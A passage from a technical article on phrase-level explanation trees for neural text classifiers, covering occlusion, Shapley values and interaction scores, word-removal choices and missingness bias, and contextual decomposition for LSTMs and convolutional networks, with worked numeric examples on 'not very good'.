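# Phrase-level explanation trees for text classifiers

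## Word scores, phrase scores and interactions

A text classifier assigns a text to one of a fixed set of categories. Researchers who explain classifiers phrase by phrase usually study sentiment classifiers, which sort reviews into positive and negative, because sentiment clearly depends on how words combine. A phrase-level explanation tree explains one decision of one classifier. The single words of the text are at the bottom of the tree, each with a score for how strongly it pushes the classifier towards a class. Phrases are above them with their own scores, and the whole text is at the top. If a phrase's score differs from what its parts would suggest, the combination itself changed the prediction.

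Almost all the classifiers discussed here are neural networks. The network turns each word into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, then combines the vectors through layers of arithmetic to produce one unnormalised score per class, called a logit. The softmax then converts the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. With two classes, the probabilities depend only on the difference between the logits. If s is the positive logit minus the negative one, the probability of "positive" is 1/(1 + e^−s), so scores of −1.0, 0 and 2.0 give probabilities of 27%, 50% and 88%. Most of the methods below explain s rather than the probability, because the probability changes less with s as it approaches 0% or 100%. Adding 2.0 to s raises the probability from 50% to 88% if s was 0, but only from 95% to 99% if s was 3.0.

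Two kinds of network recur in this literature, LSTMs and transformers. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) reads a text from left to right and keeps two vectors, a cell state c and a hidden state h. At each word t, it computes three gates, vectors of numbers between 0 and 1, from the current word and the previous hidden state. The forget gate f multiplies the old cell state, the input gate i multiplies a vector g of new information, and the output gate o controls how much of the result passes on: c_t = f_t ⊙ c_(t−1) + i_t ⊙ g_t and h_t = o_t ⊙ tanh(c_t), where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. A linear layer then computes the logits from the last hidden state. A transformer processes all the words at once. Each layer updates every word's vector with a weighted average over the words, and computes the weights (the attention) from the vectors. BERT, the transformer in most of the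 early explanation work, adds a marker to the start of the text and feeds the marker's final vector to the output layer. Its developers pretrained it to guess words hidden behind a mask token.

*Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (Saha, Majumdar and Mitra, 2022) distinguishes local explanations, which concern a model's decision on one input, from global ones, which concern its overall behaviour. Explanation trees are local. They are also post hoc, meaning that they explain a finished model's output without changing the model. The simplest related method is feature attribution, which scores each part of the input by its effect on the output. These scores are usually shown as a heatmap over the words.

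### The Stanford Sentiment Treebank

*Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank* (Socher, Perelygin and colleagues, 2013) introduced a dataset that already had the shape of an explanation tree, with human judgements in place of model scores. Socher and colleagues took 10,662 film-review excerpts that Pang and Lee had collected from Rotten Tomatoes, dropped 57 in foreign languages, and ran the rest through the Stanford Parser, which divides a sentence into grammatical phrases. They kept the parse trees in binary form, so every phrase splits into exactly two parts until only single words remain. Some excerpts contained more than one sentence, so the result was 11,855 trees containing 215,154 distinct phrases, each with a sentiment label.

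Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk supplied the labels. Each task showed ten randomly drawn phrases, each with a slider that started at neutral and had 25 positions from very negative to very positive. Three people rated each phrase. Their ratings reflect what a reader perceives, whereas the older labels for the same excerpts came from the reviewer's verdict. The two sometimes differ greatly. For example, an excerpt in which the film "ultimately feels empty and unsatisfying" had counted as positive because the full review gave three stars out of five.

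Because the phrases were drawn at random, a person who rated "surprisingly funny" would normally not have known that the review began with "Dark and disturbing". The label therefore describes the phrase apart from its sentence, which matters when comparing the labels with a model's phrase scores. The labels are also fairly rough, since Socher and colleagues reported an average variance of 9.7, or a standard deviation of about three positions on the 25-point scale. A large share of the phrases are neutral, including "but", "the" and longer fragments that express no opinion, while most whole sentences are clearly positive or negative.

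Researchers usually train on the binary version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), which has only positive and negative classes. In *Beyond Word Importance*, Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018) trained an LSTM on it that classified 87.2% of the test reviews correctly. A bag-of-words logistic regression, which ignores word order, reached 83.2%. Its logit is a constant plus the sum of one coefficient per word, so the coefficients fully explain its decisions without a special explanation method. The LSTM can also use combinations of words. The four-point gap is a reason to ask what these combinations contribute, but it is not a clean measure of their contribution because the models differ in other respects too.

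### Scoring the words of "not very good"

The sentence "not very good" is short enough to work through completely. The eight scores in the table are invented, and each represents the logit s that a classifier would give if it received only the words in the left-hand column.

| Words present | Score s | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | 0 | 50% |
| not | −0.5 | 38% |
| very | 0.1 | 52% |
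| good | 2.0 | 88% |
| not very | −0.4 | 40% |
| not good | −1.5 | 18% |
| very good | 3.0 | 95% |
| not very good | −1.0 | 27% |

The classifier labels the sentence negative, with a score of −1.0, and the explanation has to attribute this result to parts of the sentence. Occlusion removes a word and measures how much the output changes. For a single word, this is also called leave-one-out. Without "not" the score would be 3.0, so "not" gets −1.0 − 3.0 = −4.0. Without "very" it would be −1.5, so "very" gets +0.5. Without "good" it would be −0.4, so "good" gets −0.6.

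Each score correctly gives the effect of removing that one word, but the list is an odd description of the sentence. The three scores sum to −4.1, although the whole sentence scores −1.0. "Good" also gets a negative score, because it gives "not" something to negate. *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution* (Jin, Wei and colleagues, 2019) makes the same point with "not interesting", where occlusion gives "interesting" a negative score because the sentence becomes less negative without it.

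Shapley values are word scores that add up to the difference between the classifier's output on the full text and its output on the empty text. Lloyd Shapley devised the method in 1953 to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players, and here the players are the words. Starting from the empty text, one adds the words one at a time and credits each word with the change in output that follows. This change depends on the order in which the words are added, so a word's Shapley value is its average credit over every possible order, of which there are six for a three-word text.

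| Order of arrival | Credit to "not" | Credit to "very" | Credit to "good" |
|---|---|---|---|
| not, very, good | −0.5 | +0.1 | −0.6 |
| not, good, very | −0.5 | +0.5 | −1.0 |
| very, not, good | −0.5 | +0.1 | −0.6 |
| very, good, not | −4.0 | +0.1 | +2.9 |
| good, not, very | −3.5 | +0.5 | +2.0 |
| good, very, not | −4.0 | +1.0 | +2.0 |
| Average | −2.17 | +0.38 | +0.78 |

In general, the Shapley value of word i in a text of n words is the sum, over all subsets S that lack i, of |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)), where v(S) is the score of subset S. The values add up to the score of the full text minus the score of the empty one, here −1.0. Computing them exactly requires scoring all 2^n subsets, which is more than a million for a 20-word text. Reviews in SST have up to 52 words, so practical methods estimate the values from a sample of subsets.

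The Shapley value is an additive attribution, so a phrase's score is the sum of its words' scores. "Very good" therefore gets 0.38 + 0.78, or about +1.17, which is mildly positive. Adding the leave-one-out scores instead gives −0.1, and occluding the whole phrase in one step gives −1.0 − (−0.5) = −0.5. The classifier gives "very good" alone a score of 3.0. A reader with either list of word scores would conclude that "not" is a strongly negative word and that the others hardly matter. Neither list shows that the classifier scores "very good" as strongly positive and that "not" reverses this.

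The same thing happens with trained models. Murdoch and colleagues compared several word-scoring methods on their LSTM, using the phrase "used to be my favorite" from a restaurant-review dataset. On its own, "favorite" is strongly positive, with a coefficient in the 93rd percentile of a logistic regression on the same data. But leave-one-out and three other methods scored it as neutral or highly negative, because each measured the word's effect inside a phrase that "used to be" had already made negative.

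### Interaction and the tree

What the lists leave out has a simple definition. The interaction of two groups of words is the score of the combined group minus the scores of the two groups, each scored separately. In the example, "very" and "good" give

3.0 − 0.1 − 2.0 = +0.9,

so "very" amplifies "good" by almost a point beyond the little it is worth alone. "Not" and "very good" give

−1.0 − (−0.5) − 3.0 = −3.5,

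and that is the negation. Jin and colleagues took this definition from game theory, where it measures the surplus that two coalitions gain when they join. An additive attribution can never show it, since by construction the whole equals the sum of the parts and every interaction comes out as zero.

The explanation tree puts the phrase scores and the interactions in one picture:

```
              not very good   −1.0
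              (interaction −3.5)
               /            \
          not  −0.5      very good   +3.0
                         (interaction +0.9)
                          /          \
                    very  +0.1     good  +2.0
```

Reading the tree from the bottom up, "good" is positive, "very" strengthens it, and "not" reverses the result. The three words alone contribute −0.5 + 0.1 + 2.0 = 1.6, and the two interactions add 0.9 and subtract 3.5, for a total of −1.0. A different grouping gives the same total but a different explanation. If "not" joins "very" first, their interaction is 0, and the remaining −2.6 comes entirely from combining "not very" with "good". Methods for building these trees therefore need a rule for choosing the grouping. Some use the Shapley interaction index, which averages the interaction of two groups over the possible sets of other words present.

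Shapley values include the interactions between words but don't show them separately. The interaction between "very" and "good" is +0.9, the interaction between "not" and "good" is −1.5 − (−0.5) − 2.0 = −3.0, and "not" and "very" have none. A further −0.5 arises only when all three words are present. The Shapley value divides each interaction equally among the words that produce it, so "good" receives its own 2.0, half of +0.9, half of −3.0 and a third of −0.5, or about +0.78. The strongly positive word and the strong negation largely cancel, and many other combinations would give the same small positive score.

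### What it means to remove a word

The calculations above assume that a classifier can receive some of the words without the others, but there is more than one way to remove words. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, found that 26 existing explanation methods differ in just three choices: how they remove part of the input, which output of the model they examine, and how they summarise the effects. Leave-one-out and the Shapley value, as computed above, make the same first two choices and differ only in the third. The eight scores in the table depend on the first two choices, so removing words in another way would have given different scores.

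The simplest way to remove a word is to delete it. This works well for "not" in "not very good", since "very good" is still grammatical. But many deletions leave ungrammatical text, and every deletion moves the later words one place to the left. Transformers take account of position, so the change in output reflects both the missing word and the shift in position. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) avoids this shift by leaving the word in place and changing the attention mask, the table that sets which positions can use information from which, so that no position can use information from the removed word.

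A placeholder keeps a word's position in the text but replaces the word itself. In the early version of leave-one-out for neural text models, as Murdoch and colleagues describe it, a vector of zeros replaced the word's vector. Jin and colleagues used padding tokens, the blanks that bring short texts up to a common length. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) substitutes a mask token for the word's vector, on the grounds that this removes the word's meaning without giving the model an unfamiliar input. This argument is strongest for models trained with masks, such as BERT and the diffusion language model in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026). The diffusion model learned by predicting masked tokens at every position, so its mask vector is a learned representation of missing information. A language model trained only to predict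 the next word has not seen masks, so a mask may be unfamiliar to it.

Gradient methods face the same difficulty. Integrated gradients, a widely used way of scoring words, adds up the slope of the logit along a straight line from a baseline meant to represent absence to the real input. Murdoch and colleagues got usable scores only after long experimentation and correspondence with the method's inventors, and settled on a baseline of full stops. The diffusion model's developers use the mask vector as their baseline.

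Sampling takes a different route and fills the gap with words that could plausibly have stood there. A second model, trained to predict words from their surroundings, proposes replacements, and the removed word's score is the real output minus the average output over the replacements. Covert and colleagues argue that this, with replacements drawn from their distribution given the remaining words, is the only form of removal consistent with the ordinary rules of probability. It also changes the question. Suppose that half the proposals for the first slot of "not very good" are neutral, so that the text scores 3.0, and that the other half are words like "hardly", so that it stays at −1.0. The average is 1.0, and "not" gets −2.0 instead of −4.0. The score now says how much "not" matters compared with what a reader would have expected in its place. (One can also keep the phrase and sample the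 words around it. Jin and colleagues did so in order to free a phrase's score from its sentence, which is a separate aim.)

Changing one entry in the table alters several of the scores derived from it. Suppose a classifier scores "very good" at 2.2 when a padding token replaces "not", instead of 3.0 when "not" is deleted, and all the other entries stay the same. Leave-one-out for "not" falls from −4.0 to −3.2, and the Shapley values become −1.90, +0.25 and +0.65. The interaction between "not" and "very good" shrinks from −3.5 to −2.7. The one between "very" and "good" drops from +0.9 to +0.1, so the amplification almost disappears from the tree. Interactions are the more fragile quantity here because each is a small difference between larger numbers, and an error in a phrase's score carries over in full to its interaction.

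Errors of this sort can be systematic. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, use the term missingness bias for a model's tendency to drift towards one class when parts of its input are removed, even if the evidence for the right class remains. They measure it as the gap between how often the model predicts each class on full inputs and after random removals. In one of their examples, an image classifier changes its answer from "tumor" to "healthy" when black patches cover irrelevant parts of a brain scan. For text, they gave medical exam questions to the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and replaced a growing share of the words with a placeholder. They also tried dropping the tokens and hiding them with the attention mask. Across their text, image and table datasets, changing the replacement had inconsistent effects, and built-in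 support for missing values sometimes made the bias worse.

Their own remedy leaves the model unchanged and corrects its logits with a small linear adjustment, fitted so that predictions on damaged inputs match the prediction on the full input. It often reduced the bias as well as or better than retraining the model on damaged inputs. This fitting target doesn't quite suit explanation trees. Removing "not" from "not very good" ought to change the prediction, but the correction is fitted to keep it negative. With two classes the correction has only six adjustable numbers, so it can shift the general drift but has little room to undo individual negations. The resulting scores describe the classifier together with its correction, which matters when the question is about the classifier itself.

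Sridhar and colleagues also found that the bias depends strongly on the share of the input that is missing. Occluding one word of a twenty-word review removes 5% of it, but scoring that word alone, as the definition of interaction requires, removes the other 95%. The bottom row of a tree built this way therefore relies on the inputs least like the classifier's training data. Deletion tests, which check an explanation by removing the words it ranks highest, have the same problem.

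## Contextual decomposition: the contribution of a phrase inside an LSTM

Occlusion scores a phrase by changing the text, so the classifier processes inputs unlike its training data. Contextual decomposition (CD), which Murdoch and colleagues introduced in 2018, leaves the text unchanged. As the LSTM processes each word of the review, CD splits the cell state and the hidden state each into two vectors, β (beta) for what the chosen phrase has contributed and γ (gamma) for the rest. After the last word, β gives the phrase score. The split is possible because an LSTM mostly adds and multiplies, and only the sigmoid and the tanh need special treatment.

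### Cell decomposition

CD grew out of a method that scores single words. Murdoch and Szlam (2017), in *Automatic Rule Extraction from Long Short Term Memory Networks*, took the cell update c_t = f_t ⊙ c_(t−1) + i_t ⊙ g_t and substituted it into itself until the last cell state became a sum with one term per word. For "not very good" this gives

c_3 = f_3 ⊙ f_2 ⊙ i_1 ⊙ g_1 + f_3 ⊙ i_2 ⊙ g_2 + i_3 ⊙ g_3.

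Each word's term is what the LSTM added to the cell at that word, reduced by every later forget gate.

The cell state still has to pass through a tanh, and the tanh of a sum is not the sum of the tanhs. Murdoch and Szlam therefore add the terms in reading order and credit each word with the change its term makes to the tanh. If the terms are e_1, e_2 and e_3, "very" gets tanh(e_1 + e_2) − tanh(e_1), and "good" gets tanh(e_1 + e_2 + e_3) − tanh(e_1 + e_2). The credits add up to tanh(c_3) because the intermediate values cancel. Multiplying each credit by the output gate and the output weights gives a word score, and the word scores add up to the logit.

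To check the scores, Murdoch and Szlam searched for phrases of one to five words that consistently scored high, and built a classifier that looks for these phrases in order and returns the class of the first match. On Yelp reviews, it classified 86.5% correctly, against 95.3% for the LSTM and 65.0% for rules extracted the same way from gradients. On SST, the classifier trailed the LSTM by ten or eleven points. Some errors came from phrases that lose their usual meaning in context. For example, "witty dialogue" was a positive rule, but one reviewer used the phrase while complaining that the film wasted the dialogue.

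Cell decomposition is an additive attribution, so it cannot show interactions. It also mixes context into the word scores. The term for "good" is i_3 ⊙ g_3, and the LSTM computes both factors from the word "good" and from h_2, which already reflects "not very". The score of "good" therefore includes an unknown amount of the negation. CD separates the word's contribution from that of its context by decomposing the gates.

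### Splitting one step of the LSTM

The three gates and the new information g all have the same form:

```
f_t = σ(W_f x_t + V_f h_(t−1) + b_f)        forget gate
i_t = σ(W_i x_t + V_i h_(t−1) + b_i)        input gate
g_t = tanh(W_g x_t + V_g h_(t−1) + b_g)     new information
o_t = σ(W_o x_t + V_o h_(t−1) + b_o)        output gate
```

Here x_t is the vector of word t, and σ is the sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The W, V and b are learned. The vectors b are biases, constants that the LSTM adds regardless of the text.

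CD splits the hidden state and the cell state into two parts each, h_t = β_t + γ_t and c_t = β^c_t + γ^c_t, and all four parts start at zero. Because h_(t−1) is itself a sum of two parts, the expression inside each gate has four terms, which come from the current word, β_(t−1), γ_(t−1) and the bias. CD replaces the gate with a sum of four shares, one per term. The next subsection explains how it calculates them. Multiplying out the products in the cell update then gives 8 terms from the forget gate (four shares) and the old cell state (two parts), and 16 from the input gate and the new information (four shares each).

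Murdoch and colleagues sort these 24 products by origin. When the current word belongs to the phrase, a product goes to β^c if both its factors come from the word, from β or from a bias. There is one exception, the product of the two biases b_i and b_g, which goes to γ^c. That leaves 3 of the 8 products and 8 of the 16 for the phrase:

```
β^c_t = [L(W_f x_t) + L(V_f β_(t−1)) + L(b_f)] ⊙ β^c_(t−1)
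      + [L(W_i x_t) + L(V_i β_(t−1)) + L(b_i)] ⊙ [L(W_g x_t) + L(V_g β_(t−1)) + L(b_g)]
      − L(b_i) ⊙ L(b_g)
γ^c_t = c_t − β^c_t
```

L stands for a term's share of its gate. Suppose that the LSTM is reading "good" in "not very good", that the phrase is "very good", and that one entry of the vectors has these invented shares:

| | Current word ("good") | β (from "very") | γ (mainly from "not") | Bias | Total |
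|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gate i | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| New information g | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The LSTM adds 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 to the cell. CD assigns (0.3 + 0.1 + 0.5) × (0.6 + 0.2 + 0.1) − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.76 to the phrase "very good" and the remaining −0.48 to γ, which covers everything that involves "not". The small change in the cell state is therefore the sum of two large contributions with opposite signs.

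When the current word lies outside the phrase, its shares count as γ, and only 5 of the 24 products go to β^c. Before the phrase begins, β stays at zero, because every product that could enter it needs a factor from β itself. The exception for the two biases makes sure of this. If their product counted for the phrase, the phrase would collect credit before the LSTM had reached it. After the phrase ends, β continues through the later steps and loses or gains strength as the gates act on it. (Anyone who implements CD from the general formula in the appendix should note a slip. In one line the condition for a word outside the phrase reads as if the word were inside it.)

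To decompose the hidden state, CD divides tanh(c_t) into a share for β^c_t, written L(β^c_t), and a share for γ^c_t. It then multiplies each share by the output gate, so that β_t = o_t ⊙ L(β^c_t). CD does not split the output gate as it does the forget gate, because Murdoch and colleagues found that this did not improve the results.

### Sharing out a tanh

The whole construction rests on the shares, which have to satisfy tanh(y_1 + … + y_N) = L(y_1) + … + L(y_N). Murdoch and Szlam's sum of differences satisfies this for any fixed order of the terms. Words have a natural order, but the current word, β, γ and the bias do not. CD therefore takes the average over all orders:

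L(y_k) = (1/N!) × the sum, over all orders, of [tanh(sum of the terms up to and including y_k) − tanh(sum of the terms before y_k)].

This is a Shapley value with the terms as players and the tanh of their sum as the payoff. Here an exact calculation is cheap, because N is at most four and there are at most 24 orders. With two terms, y_1 = 1 and y_2 = −2, there are two:

| Order | Credit to y_1 = 1 | Credit to y_2 = −2 |
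|---|---|---|
| y_1 first | tanh(1) − tanh(0) = 0.762 | tanh(−1) − tanh(1) = −1.523 |
| y_2 first | tanh(−1) − tanh(−2) = 0.202 | tanh(−2) − tanh(0) = −0.964 |
| Average | 0.482 | −1.244 |

The shares correctly add up to tanh(−1) = −0.762. The order matters here, since y_1 gets almost four times as much credit when it comes first. The share of y_2 is below −1, which is outside the range of tanh, so a share is a credit assigned in the calculation, not a value that part of the network could output.

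Because σ(0) is 0.5, the differences for a sigmoid gate add up to 0.5 less than the gate's value, and some term has to receive the missing 0.5. The bias is the natural choice because it is present whatever the text. Murdoch and colleagues also reported better results when they used only the orders that put the bias first. The bias then gets σ(b) or tanh(b), and the other terms share the rest.

CD avoids damaged inputs, but its linearisation creates a similar problem inside the network. The credits depend on the tanh of partial sums, such as tanh(1) and tanh(−2), while the network computed only tanh(−1). The mismatch is worst where the curve is flat. If y_1 and y_2 are both 4, the tanh of their sum is almost exactly 1 and each term gets a credit of about 0.5, although removing either term would lower the output by less than 0.001.

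Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, tested CD on a task where the right scores are known. The input is a sequence of pairs of numbers. Two of the pairs carry a number in the first position, and the LSTM has to add these numbers or subtract the second from the first. The other pairs carry a number in the second position, which the LSTM has to ignore. They trained 50 LSTMs for each task, each with a single hidden unit, and measured the correlation between each relevant number and its score. For addition, CD was nearly perfect, with correlations above 0.999. For subtraction, the correlations should be +1 for the first number and −1 for the second, but CD averaged −0.26 and −0.50, and about half of its total credit went to irrelevant positions. Multiplying the gradient by the input, which takes much less computation, reached 0.98 and −0.99.

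Arras and colleagues suspect that contextual decomposition did badly on subtraction because of saturated gates, which lie in the flat part of the sigmoid, where the shares are least accurate. Subtraction depends on the gates more than addition does, because the LSTM has to keep track of which number came first. Occlusion also did badly on subtraction, probably because the LSTMs had never processed a sequence with only one relevant number.

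CD does better on text. Arras and colleagues tested a bidirectional LSTM on SST, removing up to three words per sentence, ranked by their scores. On a scale where random removal is 0 and removal in occlusion's order is 100, CD reached 92 for words that supported a correct prediction but only 36 for words that had pulled the model towards a wrong one. *Word Interdependence Exposes How LSTMs Compose Representations* (2020) cites earlier evidence that LSTMs behave almost linearly on natural text, which is a reason to expect small errors there. The toy task is harsh and has nothing to do with language, but negation also depends on order and gating, so CD's failure on subtraction is a reason for caution with the phrases that explanation trees are meant to explain.

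### The phrase score, the interaction and the phrase vector

At the last word T, the output layer multiplies the hidden state h_T by its weights W. Since h_T = β_T + γ_T, the logits are the sum of Wβ_T and Wγ_T. Wβ_T is the phrase score, with one number per class. It enters the softmax in the same place as a logistic regression coefficient, so it can be interpreted the same way. For a two-class model, Murdoch and colleagues subtract one class's score from the other's, which puts the phrase score on the scale of the logit difference s. They noticed that the two scores were nearly equal in size and opposite in sign, so the difference was about twice the size of either one.

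Scoring one phrase with CD takes about as much computation as one ordinary pass through the network. A 20-word review contains 210 phrases of adjacent words, counting single words and the whole review, so scoring them all takes about as much computation as 210 passes.

Unlike the scores in an additive attribution, CD phrase scores are not sums of word scores. When the phrase is "good", every product that pairs "good" with something from "very" goes to γ. When the phrase is "very", the same products again go to γ. They enter β only when the phrase is "very good". The difference between the phrase's score and the scores of its two parts is the CD interaction score. For the negation in the example sentence it is

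CD("not very good") − CD("not") − CD("very good").

If CD gave the three groups the invented scores of the earlier table, the interaction would again be −3.5, but it would measure something different. The table shows how the classifier scores each group alone. The CD interaction adds up the products inside the gates that pair a contribution from "not" with one from "very good", together with the changes in the shares from regrouping the terms. It therefore measures how much of the final logit CD attributes to the two groups acting on each other while the LSTM read this sentence. Of the four other methods Murdoch and colleagues compared with CD, only leave-one-out could also produce an interaction score.

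Besides a score, CD gives each phrase and each interaction a vector, β_T, in the space the output layer works in. The vector has as many entries as the hidden state, which is 168 in Murdoch and colleagues' SST model. They averaged these vectors over all occurrences in the training and validation data and looked up the nearest neighbours. The interaction in "not entertaining" was close to those in "not funny", "not engaging" and "never satisfactory". "Not bad" was close to "never dull" and "never fails", whereas "bad" itself was close to "dull" and "awful". The lists suggest that the LSTM represents negating a bad word and negating a good word differently, but the evidence is a handful of selected examples, which they call anecdotal.

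### Convolution, pooling and ReLU layers

CD can work on any network, not only an LSTM, because any network is a chain of layers. Each layer needs a rule that turns an incoming β and γ into an outgoing β and γ that sum to the layer's output. Applying these rules in turn gives a phrase score. Two groups worked out such rules for convolutional networks in 2018. In these networks, each unit computes a weighted sum over a few neighbouring inputs and adds a bias. A ReLU then replaces negative results with zero, and max-pooling keeps the largest value from a region.

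Godin, Demuynck and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Character-Aware Neural Networks for Word-Level Prediction*, applied the LSTM rules directly to convolutional networks. The weighted sum splits easily, since each input belongs either to the chosen group or to the rest. They linearised the ReLU by averaging over orders, as for the tanh, and assigned the bias to γ. For max-pooling, they found the position with the largest total and passed on its β and γ. Taking separate maxima for β and γ could have combined values from different positions, which would not add up to the network's output.

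Godin and colleagues' network read words character by character and predicted their grammatical features, so they could check the CD scores against known rules. In the Spanish word "económicas", for example, "a" marks the feminine and "s" the plural. In another test, they added an artificial character to the front of every singular word but no plural words. The network learned to rely on it, and CD always gave it the highest score. When the character appeared equally often in both classes, CD attributed the predictions to the letters of the real word instead. They note that the sum of β and γ is exact, but the split between them is approximate because it depends on the linearisation.

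Singh, Murdoch and Yu (2018), in *Hierarchical Interpretations for Neural Network Predictions*, had started with nearly the same rules and found that they did poorly on deep image classifiers. Their test case was VGG-16, a network for the ImageNet collection of photographs. The maps of scores were noisy, and some regions that should not have influenced the decision had extremely large scores. Singh and colleagues changed two rules. First, they divided each bias b between β and γ in proportion to the size of the two weighted sums:

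β_out = Wβ + b × |Wβ| / (|Wβ| + |Wγ|), and correspondingly for γ.

If Wβ is 3 and Wγ is −1, a bias of 0.8 is split into 0.6 for β and 0.2 for γ. When the chosen group is the entire input, γ should be zero. Under the old rule, γ still gained a bias at every layer, and a deeper network has more layers where this can happen. Under the new rule, γ stays zero at every layer, so the score of the entire input equals the logit. An explanation tree needs this property because its top node should show the model's actual output.

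The second change replaced the average over orders in the ReLU with a simpler rule, β_out = ReLU(β) and γ_out = ReLU(β + γ) − ReLU(β). The phrase now gets what the unit would output if β were its only input, and γ gets the difference. The two rules can disagree considerably:

| β | γ | Output of the ReLU | Average over orders: β, γ | New rule: β, γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 3 | 1 | −1, 2 | 0, 1 |
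| 2 | −3 | 0 | 1, −1 | 2, −2 |

In the first row, the new rule prevents two large opposing shares. In the second it makes them larger, so the arithmetic alone does not explain why the rule should help. Singh and colleagues support it with heat maps of a few images. Dividing the bias reduced the noise, changing the ReLU rule stopped the scores from growing unrealistically, and the two changes together gave plausible maps. Neither change had much effect on their smaller models for SST and handwritten digits. The choice of rules therefore mattered little for the text classifiers of 2018, but it became important again when researchers applied CD to transformers, which are deep.

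The new ReLU rule also brings CD closer to running the network on the phrase alone. In a stack of convolution and ReLU layers, the rest of the input now affects β only through the division of the biases. With max-pooling, it also affects β through the choice of position, because γ affects which position has the largest total.

### Which interactions belong to the phrase

In an LSTM, β only partly isolates a phrase's contribution, although Murdoch and colleagues describe it as the contributions "made solely by the given phrase". The clearest exception involves the output gate. In "not very good", the LSTM computes the gate o_3 partly from h_2, which reflects "not", and contextual decomposition multiplies the β of "very good" by the whole gate. The word "not" can therefore directly strengthen or weaken the score of "very good". Murdoch and colleagues left the gate whole only because splitting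 it did not improve the results.

CD assigns any product that pairs the phrase with an outside word to γ. This is also a choice, because the product belongs to both. Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019), in *Analysing Neural Language Models*, object that this discards information one may want to credit to the phrase. They studied an LSTM that predicts the next word. In "The boys near the car greet", the plural verb form depends on "boys", but the words in between determine when the verb is due. If the effect of those words on the gates counts only toward γ, the score for "boys" omits part of what it contributed.

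Generalised contextual decomposition (GCD), by Jumelet and colleagues, lets the user specify which kinds of products count for the phrase and compare the results. It adds the current word to β or γ before calculating the shares, which leaves 15 products instead of 24. The original rule keeps 5 of the 15. GCD's default rule adds to these the products in which an outside word acts through a gate on information from the phrase, but not those in which the phrase acts through a gate on outside information. This asymmetry comes from an earlier method by Arras and others, which gives all the credit for a product to the information rather than the gate. The default rule also adds the product of the two biases while the LSTM is reading the phrase, as Singh and colleagues had proposed. GCD also splits the output gate.

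With the invented shares from the worked step, the contribution of "very good" to that entry of the cell varies widely with the rule, although the LSTM's computation stays the same. The original rule gives 0.76. The default rule of GCD adds −0.2 × (0.6 + 0.2) = −0.16 for the input gate's share from "not" and 0.05 for the two biases, which makes 0.65. A rule that excludes every product with a bias gives 0.16.

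Jumelet and colleagues measured the effect on a real model with two layers of 650 hidden units, trained on Wikipedia. They scored the verb's singular and plural forms using only what one part of the model contributed, and counted how often the correct form scored higher. The table gives the percentages for four kinds of sentence. The last two columns use the same rule and differ only in whether the bias always comes first in the linearisation.

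| Subject of the sentence | Whole model | Subject, with biases | Biases and starting state only | Subject, no biases (all orders) | Subject, no biases (bias first) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular | 100 | 73.3 | 97.3 | 69.7 | 7.7 |
| Plural | 100 | 100 | 32.7 | 100 | 65.7 |
| Singular, with a plural noun before the verb | 87.2 | 90.3 | 98.8 | 60.5 | 14.3 |
| Plural, with a singular noun before the verb | 92.0 | 100 | 0.0 | 100 | 82.7 |

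The model predicts singular verbs by default, partly because of its bias terms, and predicts a plural only when the subject provides evidence for one. Frequency doesn't explain this, since the plural forms of these verbs were more than five times as common in the training text. Jumelet and colleagues found a similar default for "he" over "she". In a sentiment classifier, the counterpart would be a default towards one class that doesn't come from any phrase, and including the bias terms in a phrase's score would hide it.

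The two right-hand columns matter most for the reliability of CD. For a simple singular subject, the same network and the same rule give 69.7% or 7.7% depending only on where the bias comes in the averaging. Jumelet and colleagues argue for averaging over all orders, because a bias that always comes first gets a contribution that ignores the size of the other terms and usually reduces theirs. They discovered the effect after reviewers had read the paper, and recalculated everything. Singular verbs still relied on the biases much more than plural ones, but the individual numbers changed a lot. A CD score therefore means little unless one knows how it treats biases, and small differences between two phrase scores may come from the rules.

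The part that CD cannot assign cleanly is also useful. *Word Interdependence Exposes How LSTMs Compose Representations* uses the error of the linear approximation to measure how strongly two groups of words depend on each other. *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (2020) applies such a measure to parsed sentences and finds that the dependence weakens as the groups lie further apart in the grammatical tree, even when the number of words between them is the same. This suggests that the remainder is more than numerical noise.

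Splitting the output gate, as GCD does, removes one way for outside words to affect β, but they can still affect it through the linearisation. In the worked tanh example, if the phrase contributes y_1 = 1 to the cell state and the rest contributes y_2 = −2, the phrase gets a score of 0.482. If the cell state contained only the phrase's part, the score would be tanh(1) = 0.762. The same phrase gets different scores because the share assigned to each term in a gate or tanh depends on the other terms.

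## Context independence: scoring a phrase apart from its sentence

CD gives a phrase different scores in different sentences, which Jin and colleagues regard as a flaw. They argue that the interactions in a tree are correct only if every phrase has a score that does not depend on the surrounding words. They call this property context independence and propose two phrase scores designed to have it. Sampling and Contextual Decomposition (SCD) modifies CD, and Sampling and Occlusion (SOC) modifies occlusion.

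### From interactions to context independence

The argument starts from the definition of interaction, which is the score of a combined phrase minus the scores of its two parts. Game theory has the same quantity with one more ingredient, a set S of other words that are already present. If v(S) is the classifier's score for the words in S, the marginal interaction of the phrases p₁ and p₂ is

[v(S ∪ p₁ ∪ p₂) − v(S)] − [v(S ∪ p₁) − v(S)] − [v(S ∪ p₂) − v(S)].

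Each bracket is a phrase score, the amount that a phrase adds to S. The bracket for p₁ does not contain p₂, so the score of p₁ must not change when p₂ changes, and vice versa. If a method's scores break this rule, the subtraction does not give the interaction.

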